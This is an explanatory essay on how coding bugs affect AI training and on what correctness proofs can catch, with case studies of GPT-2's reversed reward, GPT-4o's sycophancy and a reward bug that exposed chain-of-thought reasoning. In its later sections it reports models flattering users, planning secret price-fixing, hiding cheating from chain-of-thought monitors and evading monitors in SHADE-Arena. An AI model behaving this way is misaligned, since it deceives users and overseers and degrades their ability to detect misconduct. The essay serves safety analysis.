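# Programming errors in AI systems and the case for proving software correct

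## Programming errors, specifications and proofs

A programming error, or bug, is a place where code does something other than what its programmers intended. Most bugs do little more than waste someone's time. Some people who work on AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, worry about a worse case. A developer chooses sensible goals and a sound training method for a powerful AI system, but a mistyped line of code makes the computers carry out a different method. In principle, computer science has long had a remedy for bugs, which is to specify exactly what a program must do and then prove mathematically that the program does it. How much this remedy can help with AI depends first on how much of an AI system is a program.

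### What people program and what the system learns

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. No person writes the weights; a training program, which is ordinary code, sets them. It feeds the model text, measures the error in its prediction of the next word, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

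In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published nanochat, a small but complete ChatGPT-style system with about 8,000 lines of code (Willison, *nanochat*, 2025). One model built with that code has 561 million weights, according to a user's description on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That is roughly 70,000 learned numbers for every line of code. The code cuts text into pieces the model can handle, trains the model on raw text and then on conversations, tests it, runs it and serves it to users over the web (project summary, PyPI's *nanochat* page).

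A large developer needs more code than this. Its data pipeline gathers and filters the training text, and its training loop adjusts the weights. During reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives scores for them, reward code computes the scores and so determines what training reinforces. An evaluation harness gives the model test tasks and grades the results, serving software delivers the finished model to users, and a sandbox confines the model to a closed-off environment while it runs its own programs. Ordinary bugs occur in all of these. The essay *AI Is Not Software* makes the same distinction between the code that builds a model, which is software, and the resulting model, which is not.

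Trained models also fail differently from ordinary software. *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, a 2025 essay for non-specialists, describes the assumptions people carry over from ordinary software to AI. An engineer can trace an ordinary bug to a line of code, correct it and add a test to keep the bug from returning. A trained model has no such line to correct, because its behaviour comes from the combined effect of more data than anyone can read. One public dataset, FineWeb, contains about 11.25 trillion words, or some 85,000 years of reading. After retraining, a developer knows only that the fault no longer appears on the prompts somebody tried.

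The same essay attributes almost all bad behaviour to the training data. That is probably right in the usual case, but it overlooks the code that uses the data to train the model. If a bug in the pipeline swaps the labels "good answer" and "bad answer", training will produce a model that favours bad answers. Someone who inspects the weights won't find the coding error in them. Fixing the code corrects the next training run but doesn't change the weights already trained.

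### Two questions about a system

Code can be judged wrong only against some standard. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, written separately from the program. A correctness proof is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification for every input the proof covers. Formal methods are techniques that apply mathematical logic to specifying or checking software, and correctness proofs are the most demanding of them.

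*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) distinguishes verification from validity, which people easily confuse. Verification ("Did I build the system right?") concerns whether a system has the formal properties that its designers wrote down. Validity ("Did I build the right system?") concerns whether people want a system with those properties. The paper gives the general form of a verification theorem as "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ".

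A system with such a theorem can still go wrong in two ways. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, or the system may satisfy ψ when ψ is a bad requirement. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is required to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its own container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, forever. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. No proof can catch this kind of mistake, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check ψ against. Russell and colleagues add that people who verify software commonly observe that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

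They also point out that φ is much easier to state for traditional software, which runs on a fixed and known machine, than for a robot, which acts in surroundings that its designer knows only in part. In practice, people make mistakes even about the fixed and known machine, and the best-known case involves one of the shortest programs that anyone has proved correct.

### A proof worked through

Binary search looks for a target value t in a sorted list of n values, A[0] to A[n−1], the way people look up a name in a phone book. It checks the middle value, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the target, and repeats with the remaining half.

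```
low = 0
high = n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if A[mid] = t:  return mid
    if A[mid] < t:  low = mid + 1
    otherwise:      high = mid - 1
return -1
```

With the list 3, 8, 15, 21, 40 and the target 21, the program first checks position 2 (counting from zero), finds 15, and moves low to 3. The new middle is position 3, which holds 21, so the program returns 3.

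Programmers often make mistakes in binary search code. Dasdan (2026) recalls in *Binary Search Variants* that Jon Bentley asked professional programmers at IBM and Bell Labs to write a binary search and gave them thirty minutes to test and fix their code. About 90% of the programs still had bugs. A 1988 study found correct code in five of twenty textbooks.

The specification has two parts. The precondition, which must hold when the program starts, is that the list is in ascending order, with repeats allowed. The postcondition, which must hold when the program stops, is that it has returned a position where t appears, or −1 if t is not in the list.

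The proof relies on a third statement, the loop invariant, which must be true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. In this program, the invariant is that every value to the left of low is smaller than t and every value to the right of high is larger than t. It holds at the start because there are no values to the left of position 0 or to the right of position n−1. Now suppose it holds at the top of some round, and the program finds that A[mid] is smaller than t. Because the list is in order, every value to the left of mid is no larger than A[mid] and therefore also smaller than t, so the invariant still holds when the program moves low to mid + 1. A symmetric argument covers the case where A[mid] is larger than t.

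The loop can end in only two ways. If the program returned mid, it had just checked that t is at that position. If low has passed high, every position is either left of low or right of high, so by the invariant every value is either smaller or larger than t. The target is therefore absent, and −1 is the right answer. The loop must end because each round removes at least the position mid from the finite stretch between low and high.

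This argument does not depend on the list's length or on which numbers it contains, so it covers every sorted list. Testing cannot cover them all, because a list of just ten 32-bit numbers can have 2³²⁰ different contents.

The argument also shows where a faulty version fails. Suppose a programmer writes "high = mid" instead of "high = mid − 1". The invariant still holds, but if low and high both equal 3 and A[3] is too large, high stays at 3 and the program loops forever. Dasdan tested this version in Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research. In Dafny, the programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants beside the code, and an automated prover tries to verify them. Dafny rejected the program, reporting that the loop might make no progress. It also rejected five other deliberately broken programs and accepted all 21 correct ones.

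Somebody still has to supply the invariant, though it can sometimes be derived. *Loop invariants* (2012) derives the invariant of binary search from the postcondition by replacing the fixed ends of the list with two movable ones. But invariants are generally much harder to write than preconditions and postconditions, according to *Inferring Loop Invariants by Mutation, Dynamic Analysis, and Static Checking* (2014), because they depend on how a particular program works. Two search programs can share a postcondition and need quite different invariants.

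### The overflow

Bentley proved a version of binary search correct in his book *Programming Pearls* (1986), and also tested it. Bloch (2006) later reported in *Extra, Extra* that it had a bug. The version Bloch had written for Java's standard library also had a bug, which had been there for about nine years when it broke somebody's program.

The proof above has the same gap. It assumes that mid lies between low and high, as the average of two integers always does in mathematics. But computers commonly store an integer in 32 bits, and the largest number that fits is 2,147,483,647. In Java, a sum above that limit wraps round to a negative number. If low is 1,200,000,000 and high is 1,900,000,000, their true sum is 3,100,000,000, which does not fit, so the machine computes 3,100,000,000 − 2³² = −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, and the program tries to read a list entry at that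 negative position. Java then stops with an error, while in C the consequences are unpredictable.

The bug appears only in lists of about a billion entries or more. Nobody had lists that long in the 1980s, but Bloch writes that they were common at Google by 2006. One repair is to compute low + (high − low)/2, which gives 1,550,000,000 here and always stays within the permitted range. Bloch's separate repair for C violated the C standard, and he corrected it in 2008 after a reader from Nokia wrote in.

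In Russell and colleagues' terms, the theorem was sound but φ was false. Bentley's reasoning was correct for integers with no upper limit, but the program ran on integers that had one. Automated provers do not remove this danger by themselves, because someone still has to think of the limit and specify it. Dafny's ordinary integers also have no upper limit, and the prover rejected the old formula only after Dasdan added an explicit condition that the sum stay below the 32-bit maximum. Python's standard library still uses the same formula (as of version 3.13), which is harmless there because Python's integers can grow as large as memory allows. Copying the line into Java or C would introduce the bug.

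People mostly prove larger programs correct with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle that mechanically checks every step of the proofs they write in it. The proof checker is the small part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects each step. The trusted base is everything people take for granted when they rely on a proof: the hardware, the compiler that translates the code into machine instructions, the proof checker, any unproved code and the specification. Bentley's error came from the machine's arithmetic, which was part of his trusted base.

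### Which failures of AI systems are bugs?

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what the people it works for intend. A bug can cause this. Suppose the reward code should return the score human raters gave an answer, but a programmer types a minus sign in front of it. A good answer with a score of 0.9 now gets a reward of −0.9, and a poor one with a score of 0.2 gets −0.2. Training favours answers with higher rewards, so it favours the poor answer over the good one, and the worst answers most of all. OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in 2019 while training its model GPT-2. This is a bug by any definition, because the programmer's intention is plain and the code departs from it at one identifiable character. Anyone who tried to prove that the code meets the one-line specification "return the raters' score" would fail, and would find the minus sign.

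The sycophancy of GPT-4o is a harder case. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* reproduces a chat in which a user says they feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model responds with admiration. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

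According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

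OpenAI names no coding error in the sycophancy incident. As far as anyone outside the company can tell, the code correctly computed a reward that its designers had chosen badly. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a note on OpenAI's post of the same title, called the incident "an AI personality bug", which is fair in everyday speech. Lambert treats it as over-optimisation, in which training hard on a reward that only approximates what people want serves them better for a while and then worse. A proof that the reward code combined its signals exactly as designed would presumably have succeeded, and the model would still have flattered people.

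OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy, so GPT-4o did fail a written requirement. But the Model Spec is written in prose and covers the behaviour of the finished model. It doesn't specify the reward code, and nobody knows how to derive a specification of that code from it.

Strategic deception, in which a model hides an objective of its own from the people who test it, can occur without a coding error or a badly chosen reward. Even if the training code works and the reward ranks behaviour just as the developer would, training acts only on what the model does. A model that has somehow acquired another objective, but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, therefore receives the same reward as an honest one.

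Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), also posted to the forum LessWrong, tries to say how much of misalignment is bug-like. Its author is chief technology officer of a company whose business is verification, and he has spent his career on systematic testing of chips and self-driving cars, so he has both relevant experience and a stake in the answer. On his account "bug" and "misalignment" overlap and neither contains the other. He imagines a medical AI that fails in six ways:

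- It marks borderline symptoms as resolved, because the reward favours this and nobody said it was wrong.
- It is careful only when a doctor is watching, because in its training data the severe cases were the ones with a doctor present.
- It prescribes an overpriced treatment and believes its own medical rationale.
- It cuts corners in full knowledge that it should not.
- It cuts corners and hides the fact where it expects a check.
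- It has a hidden objective and adapts its behaviour to the whole process of testing.

He places the first five in the overlap, since testers can find such failures and developers can then fix them, often by improving the specification. He places strategic deception outside it. In practice, he worries most about the "spec bug", a requirement that nobody wrote because nobody thought of the situation. In his example, nobody had specified that a robot doing nothing can be unsafe, and a delivery robot that stood still blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a crossing.

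The overlap is probably smaller than he suggests. For example, Foretellix would test the AI that is careful only in front of doctors on severe cases with no doctor present, which would expose the false connection and let the developer break it. But retraining might teach the model some third rule that happens to fit the enlarged data, rather than to be careful in severe cases. The objection from *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* applies here, because the developer knows only about the cases somebody tried. Testing can reveal such a failure just as it can reveal a bug, but nobody can be sure of having removed the failure, as they could with a bug.

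His evidence that most failures seen today are bug-like is also weak. He maps his six cases onto the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's report on how it tested the two models, and calls the exercise very tentative. He found no clean example in the card of the first two cases, which are the most bug-like. The prominent failures involved a model acting against what it knew people wanted. In one business simulation, the model declined in writing to join a price-fixing scheme while privately planning to match the cartel's prices. He suggests that laboratories may fix the simple failures before they write the card. That may well be right, but then his claim rests on his own experience in other industries, and the card does little to support it.

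*When is misalignment just a bug?* makes weaker claims about strategic deception. In the forum discussion, one commenter still doubted that broader testing helps against a capable deceiver, because its behaviour would depend only on whether it is being evaluated, which testers cannot easily vary. The author conceded that testing a finished system is not enough against a fully formed adversary. He replied that models recognise evaluations by a bundle of cues, which testers can measure and reduce, and that deception may develop gradually in training, so earlier snapshots of the model could reveal it. He added that snapshots would help only if training builds up the deception step by step, and not if the model works it out by reasoning on the spot.

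Part of the disagreement is about what "bug" means. In the broad sense, a bug is any failure that testing can find and a better requirement can fix, which includes GPT-4o's flattery and most of the imaginary medical AI's problems. In the narrow sense, a bug is code that doesn't do what its programmers intended, which includes the minus sign but none of the six medical cases. The narrow sense suits the question of what proofs can do, because a correctness proof shows that code meets its specification, not that the specification is good.

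## The argument that one programming error could undo a sound alignment method

To get from a mistyped minus sign to a catastrophe, the argument needs four premises:

1. Large software contains errors, including some that its programmers have not found.
2. Some of these errors redirect a capable AI system, or disable a safeguard, and leave the system as competent as before.
3. Such an error may go unnoticed until the system has acted.
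4. The harm may be irreversible, so that correcting the code afterwards does not help.

An alignment method is a way of training a system to pursue what its developers intend. If all four premises hold, a programming error can undo a sound alignment method.

Few people would dispute that large software contains errors. Professional programmers got a ten-line search routine wrong, and the code that trains a large model is far longer. It is less certain that a single error would redirect the system toward a different goal while leaving it competent, escape the developers' notice, and do irreversible harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a system's code has 1,000 undiscovered errors, that one error in 1,000 redirects the system in this way, that developers miss one in 100 of those, and that one in 100 of the missed ones does irreversible harm. The expected number of catastrophes is then 1 in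 10,000. Nobody knows the real figures, and a tenfold change in any one of them changes the result tenfold.

The premise about competence is the least obvious. An ordinary bug makes a program crash or do its job worse, and a system that does its job badly is usually not much of a threat. An error could do something more dangerous by three routes:

- A corrupted objective: training pushes the model towards something its developers did not choose.
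- A corrupted measurement: developers get a false picture of the model. This can happen, for instance, if reward code reads the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) and training then favours reasoning that merely looks good.
- An exploitable hole: a flaw that may do no harm until an attacker, or the AI itself, searches for it and uses it.

The corrupted objective has a well-known example from 2019.

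### The sign error in GPT-2's training

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. They gave the model an opening of 32 to 64 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and it wrote 24 more. Human labellers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations of the same opening. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to score continuations. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with two million continuations, to train GPT-2 to earn higher scores.

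The labellers' instructions on offensive material required them to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never choose it, even if its attitude was positive.

The method worked well when the code was correct. After training on only 5,000 human comparisons, the model wrote continuations that labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. But a refactor, a rewrite meant to tidy code without changing what it does, introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

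OpenAI remarked in its announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), that a bug in any component would break the whole system. People still discuss this bug because it left the system working. Ziegler and colleagues called it remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

### Why the output was fluent

Gibberish is what they would have expected, and the reason lies in the formula for the reward. The reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what the labellers have seen. A model that chases its scores without restraint soon finds strings that score well and mean nothing. In one test without any restraint, the model wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-2, and trained on the combined reward

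R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ).

Here x is the opening, y is the continuation, and r is the reward model's score. The original model writes y with probability ρ(y|x), the model in training writes it with probability π(y|x), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is large when the model in training is far more likely to write y than the original model. Its average over the output of the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from ρ, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

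It is possible to work out which model earns the highest average R. Let Z be the sum of ρ(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) over all continuations, and let π\* be the model that writes y with probability ρ(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z. A little algebra turns the average of R into

β log Z − β KL(π, π\*).

Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its best value, zero, when π equals π\*. Ideal training therefore multiplies each continuation's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Text that the original model almost never produces stays almost impossible unless its reward is enormous.

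To see the effect of the signs, suppose the model can produce only four kinds of output, with the original probabilities and rewards in the table. If β is 0.25, each output's probability is multiplied by exp(4r).

| Output | Original share ρ | Reward r | Share after correct training | Value when all of R is reversed | Share when only r is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 0 | 15.5% | 0.03 | 2.9% |
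| Kind | 9% | 1 | 84.5% | −0.40 | 0.005% |
| Abusive | 1% | −2 | 0.00006% | 3.15 | 97.1% |
| Gibberish | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0 | almost none | 23.03 | almost none |

Correct training makes about 85% of the output kind, because kind text has a relative weight of 0.09 × e⁴ ≈ 4.91, while neutral text has a weight of 0.90 and the rest has almost none.

Suppose a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the whole of R. Training then maximises −r + β log(π/ρ), which turns the penalty into a bonus for writing what the original model would not have written. The best strategy is to produce the same kind of output every time, and the fifth column gives each choice's value. Constant abuse scores 2 + 0.25 × log(100), or about 3.15. Constant gibberish gets nothing from the reward model but a bonus of 0.25 × log(10⁴⁰), or about 23, so it scores far higher.

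These values show where the optimum lies, but training may not reach it. If a model produced gibberish only once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, the gibberish would never appear during training. But a real model writes one token at a time, so training can favour slightly odd tokens, then odder ones, until the output gradually becomes nonsense.

If another error flips the penalty's sign again, the objective becomes −r − β log(π/ρ). The penalty again keeps the model's language natural, so it writes as fluently as ever, but the reward still has the wrong sign. The optimal share of each kind of text is now proportional to ρ·exp(−4r). Abusive text gets a weight of 0.01 × e⁸ ≈ 29.8 and neutral text keeps its weight of 0.90, so about 97% of the output is abusive.

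This account depends on how one reads the paper's brief description of the bug. Ziegler and colleagues write that it flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. If "the reward" meant only the reward model's score r, the result would be −r + β log(π/ρ), which would have produced gibberish, contrary to what they saw. If it meant the whole of R, the penalty was flipped twice and kept its correct sign, as their result requires. This second reading is consistent with the paper's description of the training procedure, which also calls R the reward.

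A video script by Jai and Writer, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the same account and adds that OpenAI has never revealed the exact details. A single faulty line could have caused the double flip. For example, the code might compute R as f(r + f(−β log(π/ρ))), where f is a small helper function that should return its input unchanged. If a refactor makes f return its input with the sign reversed, the result is −r − β log(π/ρ). This is only a guess at the mechanism.

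The labellers had clear instructions to mark explicit text down, but the code reversed their ratings. Jai and Writer therefore seem wrong to present the episode as a failure to specify what OpenAI wanted.

A penalty of this kind also leaves the model a lot of room to change. For the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. A model restricted to one kind of text, which the original produced with probability p, has a divergence of log(1/p). With 10 nats, the model could therefore write only a kind of text that appeared in about one in 22,000 of the original's continuations. If the faulty run had a similar setting, that would explain how the text could be explicit after any opening and still be grammatical.

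The paper itself has a sign error in its formula for training the reward model. It gives the loss, the quantity that training minimises, as the logarithm of the probability the reward model assigns to the labeller's choice. Minimising that would teach the reward model to prefer what labellers rejected, so the formula needs a minus sign in front. Labellers liked the trained models' outputs, so the error is presumably in the paper and not in the code.

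### How much the case supports the argument

The GPT-2 episode is good evidence that an error can redirect a system without making it incompetent. A reversed score contains the same information about people's preferences as the correct one. The model still trained on all the labellers' work, but it learned to produce what they liked least.

Few errors have this property. Suppose a bug attaches each score to a randomly chosen answer from the same batch. Good and bad answers then receive the same score on average, so the model learns nothing from the labellers. Many bugs in training code are probably more like this mix-up than like a reversed sign.

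The effect of a reversed reward also depends on what the reward measures. If a coding model is rewarded only for passing tests, reversing the reward trains it to write programs that fail them, which are useless and very easy to notice. If the reward also penalizes security holes, reversing it rewards the model for writing insecure code. The GPT-2 model produced the kind of text it did because its labellers had instructions about that kind of text.

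The case gives weaker support to the premise that nobody notices in time. The researchers didn't notice the problem until the run ended, but nothing irreversible had happened. According to Jai and Writer, the researchers then fixed the code and trained new models.

The team could also have caught the error sooner. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller stop a training run, much as Toyota workers can pull an Andon cord to halt the assembly line. An automatic stop was also possible. In the team's method, labellers track progress by comparing the new model's output with the original's at a steady rate throughout training. If the faulty run included these comparisons, the new model's share of wins must have collapsed, and a few lines of code could have ended the run during the night.

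Some people doubt that proofs could have helped. In a LessWrong discussion, *Is anyone working on formally verified AI toolchains?*, one contributor suspected that the sign of the reward is part of the specification, so theorem provers would add little to a whiteboard and a few simple tests. This is a fair point about new reward code, since a person who gets the sign wrong in the code may also get it wrong in the specification. It is less convincing for a refactor, where the old code serves as the specification and the new code only has to produce the same numbers. But the contributor is right that a simple test would have been enough, because comparing the old and new code on one example would have exposed the error.

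### The 2020 dispute over the odds

In 2020 a pseudonymous LessWrong user, Anirandis, asked in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug?* whether the GPT-2 error should change anyone's mind about the risk of a much worse one. Anirandis feared that a sign error in a far more capable system could lead it to seek the opposite of what people value, with results worse than extinction.

One commenter put the chance below one in a million that a system would start out knowing nothing, train on the negative of the intended objective, and kill everyone before anybody noticed a problem. The commenter had made this mistake many times in experiments, and the system had just failed to learn. The commenter would have given an even lower estimate if not for a general distrust of very small probabilities.

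Another commenter recalled an initial estimate of about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and lowered it to about 1 in 30,000 after reading the replies. Anirandis thought even that was far too high for an outcome so bad.

The higher figure is about 33 times the lower one, but they measure different things. The lower one is the probability of the outcome if the sign error has already happened. The higher one seems to cover the whole chain of events, including the error, so on the first commenter's view it should be even smaller than the lower one. Both are based only on personal experience and one incident, and the reasons given for them are more useful than the numbers.

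In *All of Dach's Comments + Replies*, the LessWrong user Dach argued that an error like the one in GPT-2 becomes clear very early in training, before the usual worries about controlling an advanced system apply. Others added that the developers would then switch the system off, and that no system would learn fast enough to stop them. One of them said that OpenAI had done this, but the training run actually continued to the end. This didn't matter because the model was harmless enough.

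Another objection was that a reversed system would have to be nearly perfect in every other way to aim at the worst outcome for people, because it would need an accurate picture of what is good for them. With a poor picture, it would more likely treat people as raw material. This objection is strong against Anirandis's concern, which was an outcome worse than death. It is much weaker against ordinary catastrophe, since a system that uses people as raw material still kills them. It also implies that a reversal would be worse as developers get better at teaching a system what people value.

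Dach made the related point that only a few of the signs in a large program would reverse its whole purpose if flipped, and used the forum's own software as an analogy. If a programmer reverses the order in which the site sorts comments, readers see the worst-rated comments first. If the programmer instead makes each upvote lower a comment's score, comments nobody has voted on come first, which is odd but isn't the reverse of the intended order.

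The people who stayed worried mostly doubted the safeguards. They thought an important system might learn faster than anyone expects, or its operators might be grossly negligent. In a related exchange, someone observed that organisations rely on checking tools, careful developers and automated tests, but each of these sometimes fails, so at some point all of them will fail together. The writer Gwern described an error that doesn't require a training run. A programmer changes the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database and forgets to update some of the programs that read it, and a system that is still learning from live data begins to work against its own target. Testing before release would not catch this error because it is introduced afterwards.

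One participant expected another sign error to occur but to have little effect on the world. Another participant thought preventing one would take little effort, perhaps an extra hour of reading the code. The reply was that lecturing machine-learning researchers about sign errors might only persuade them that people who worry about AI are cranks.

### Whether a reversed system would still fail to learn

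The estimate of less than one in a million was for a system that starts with no knowledge. GPT-2 already fit that description poorly, because it had learned to write from web text before anyone gave it a reward. Developers now routinely train in this order, adding reinforcement learning to a model that already knows a great deal. If the reward is reversed at that stage, the model is capable enough to pursue the wrong objective, so the prediction that it would fail to learn no longer holds.

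To the commenter, a bug of this sort seemed possible if people inserted a goal into a system that was already very capable and took the goal literally, but the commenter seriously doubted that developers would build AI that way. Present practice lies somewhere between the two cases. The capability comes first, but reinforcement learning then changes behaviour gradually instead of inserting a goal in one step, and people can look at the output along the way.

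Anirandis also asked whether a reversed system might pretend to be well behaved during training and turn on people later. Someone replied, on a similar assumption, that the skills for deception take time to train, and that the worry would make sense only if the capabilities were in place before the goal. Capabilities now largely do come first, and the model in Anthropic's price-fixing simulation had the skill to say one thing and plan another.

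There is still good reason to expect people to notice a reversed reward. A fully reversed reward gives the highest score to whatever the raters would dislike most, and raters can only dislike what they see. A model that hid its bad behaviour would look good to them and so score badly. Training therefore pushes the model towards bad behaviour that is as conspicuous as possible, as it did in 2019. Dach's claim that the error shows early still holds despite the change in how developers build models, provided that somebody or something is watching the output.

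The objection that people would notice a reversed reward is weaker when only part of the reward is reversed. Suppose that a reward has 20 components and the faulty one applies to a single type of task, which makes up one in 10,000 of the training examples. The model then improves at nearly everything, the average score rises as expected, and a person who reads 200 samples has about a 2% chance of seeing even one affected task. One of the sceptics made a similar point in 2020, saying that the real danger is the subtle flaw nobody spots. But a flaw confined to one type of task also affects less of the system's behaviour. This tends to be true of the errors that are hardest to notice, while the argument depends on an error that is both hidden and consequential.

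### What about other kinds of error?

A reversed sign is the easiest case for the argument because it clearly turns a good objective into a bad one. It is much harder to explain how other bugs would do comparable harm. The person who asked about formally verified toolchains described a world that solves alignment but dies anyway because of a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous processes finishes first. One respondent did not see how a race condition could become an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or future.

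The objection that nobody in the discussion explained how a race condition would lead to catastrophe deserves more weight than it usually gets. In training code, a race condition would most naturally crash the program, or make some scores or weight updates arrive late or go to the wrong place. Such mix-ups make a model worse at its task without turning it towards another one. Anyone arguing for catastrophe would have to explain which two processes collide, what wrong value results, and why that value steers the system in a harmful direction instead of merely adding noise.

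A more plausible scenario involves an exploitable error. Suppose a sandbox checks whether a command is permitted and runs it a moment later. A program that changes the command in between gets past the check. This might happen by accident once in a billion commands and do no harm, but an attacker, or an AI that searches for such flaws, can trigger it deliberately and as often as it likes, so the harm depends much less on luck.

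### Goals whose opposite is harmless

Developers could also accept that sign errors will happen and choose goals that would not be terrible if reversed. In the entry *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) proposed the general principle that the design of an artificial general intelligence should be far from any design that would lead to a hyperexistential outcome. An artificial general intelligence is a system about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. Yudkowsky calls an outcome hyperexistential if it is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

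In his example, developers write an exact description of everything people value, V, into the first such system. A system that maximises V is very close in design to one that maximises −V, and the developers may not be certain that they have made the system pursue V correctly. By this reasoning, it would be safer to give the first system a goal that contains much less information about human values, because the opposite of that goal would also contain less.

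Suppose that, in the toy case, the developers give abuse a reward of 0, the same as neutral text, instead of marking it down. If the reward is then reversed while the penalty still works, about 99% of the output is neutral and only about 1% is abusive, down from 97%. But when training works correctly, abuse appears about once in 580 outputs, compared with about once in 1.7 million under the original reward. The change reduces the harm from a rare error but makes abuse some 3,000 times more common in everyday use. That is a bad tradeoff for a chatbot, but it could be a good one for a system whose reversal might be worse than extinction.

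Other proposals try to avoid the trade-off. In one from Yudkowsky's entry, as Anirandis describes it, the developers add to V a term W that makes the system avoid something arbitrary and harmless above all else. If the sign of the total flips, the system pursues the harmless thing and ignores people's values. Anirandis pointed out to Dach that this fails if only the sign of V flips, because W still works as intended and the system pursues −V. Dach disliked giving a powerful system goals unrelated to human values unless there was no alternative.

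Anirandis also raised Stuart Armstrong's idea of a goal that leads to the same outcome whether the system maximises or minimises it. Suppose U scores outcomes from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and X is a trivial feature of the world that the system can set to 1 or −1, such as the position of a switch. The system's goal is to maximise X times U, which it does best by setting X to 1 and bringing about the best outcome. If an error makes it minimise the product instead, it does best by setting X to −1 and still bringing about the best outcome.

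This protection works even if the error puts a minus sign directly in front of U, but it fails if the error comes earlier, in the code that computes U. Developers would normally compute a raw score and then rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. If the raw score has the wrong sign, the best outcome gets 0 and the worst gets 1, so the system sets X to 1 and pursues the worst outcome. The protection covers the sign errors its designers anticipated, but someone still has to check the code that computes U.

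## Errors in training, testing and serving code: what has happened so far

The GPT-2 error corrupted a model's objective, and anyone who read the output could tell. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed a different kind of error in the training of its Claude models. The error probably left the models' objectives much as the company intended, but it may have made one way of checking the models less reliable.

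### Reward code that read the chain of thought

Overseers can read Claude's chain of thought for signs that the model intends to cheat or deceive, as long as training has not taught it to make its reasoning look good. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the chain of thought out of the reward code's input during reinforcement learning, so that rewards depend only on what the model does.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that this separation had failed in places. A technical error in some training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, let the reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The affected episodes were limited to operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error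 affected the training of two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

To see what such an error can do, suppose a model does an office task honestly in 90% of its attempts. In 5% it cheats and writes its plan in the chain of thought, and in another 5% it cheats without mentioning it. The grader doesn't detect the cheating, so every attempt earns a reward of 1 and training doesn't change these percentages. A monitor that reads the chain of thought catches half of the cheating.

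The grader could also read the reasoning and give 0 to every attempt with a written plan to cheat. Under the formula for ideal training from the GPT-2 case, with β again at 0.25, honest work would then rise to 94.6% of attempts, silent cheating would rise to 5.3%, and openly planned cheating would fall to 0.1%. Total cheating would fall by a little under half. The monitor would catch one attempt in a thousand instead of one in twenty, so its users would think cheating had fallen about fifty-fold. The model would be as good at office work as before and slightly more honest, but the monitor would measure its cheating less accurately.

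Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep a secret or to reason without showing it. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. With a long chain of thought, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%.

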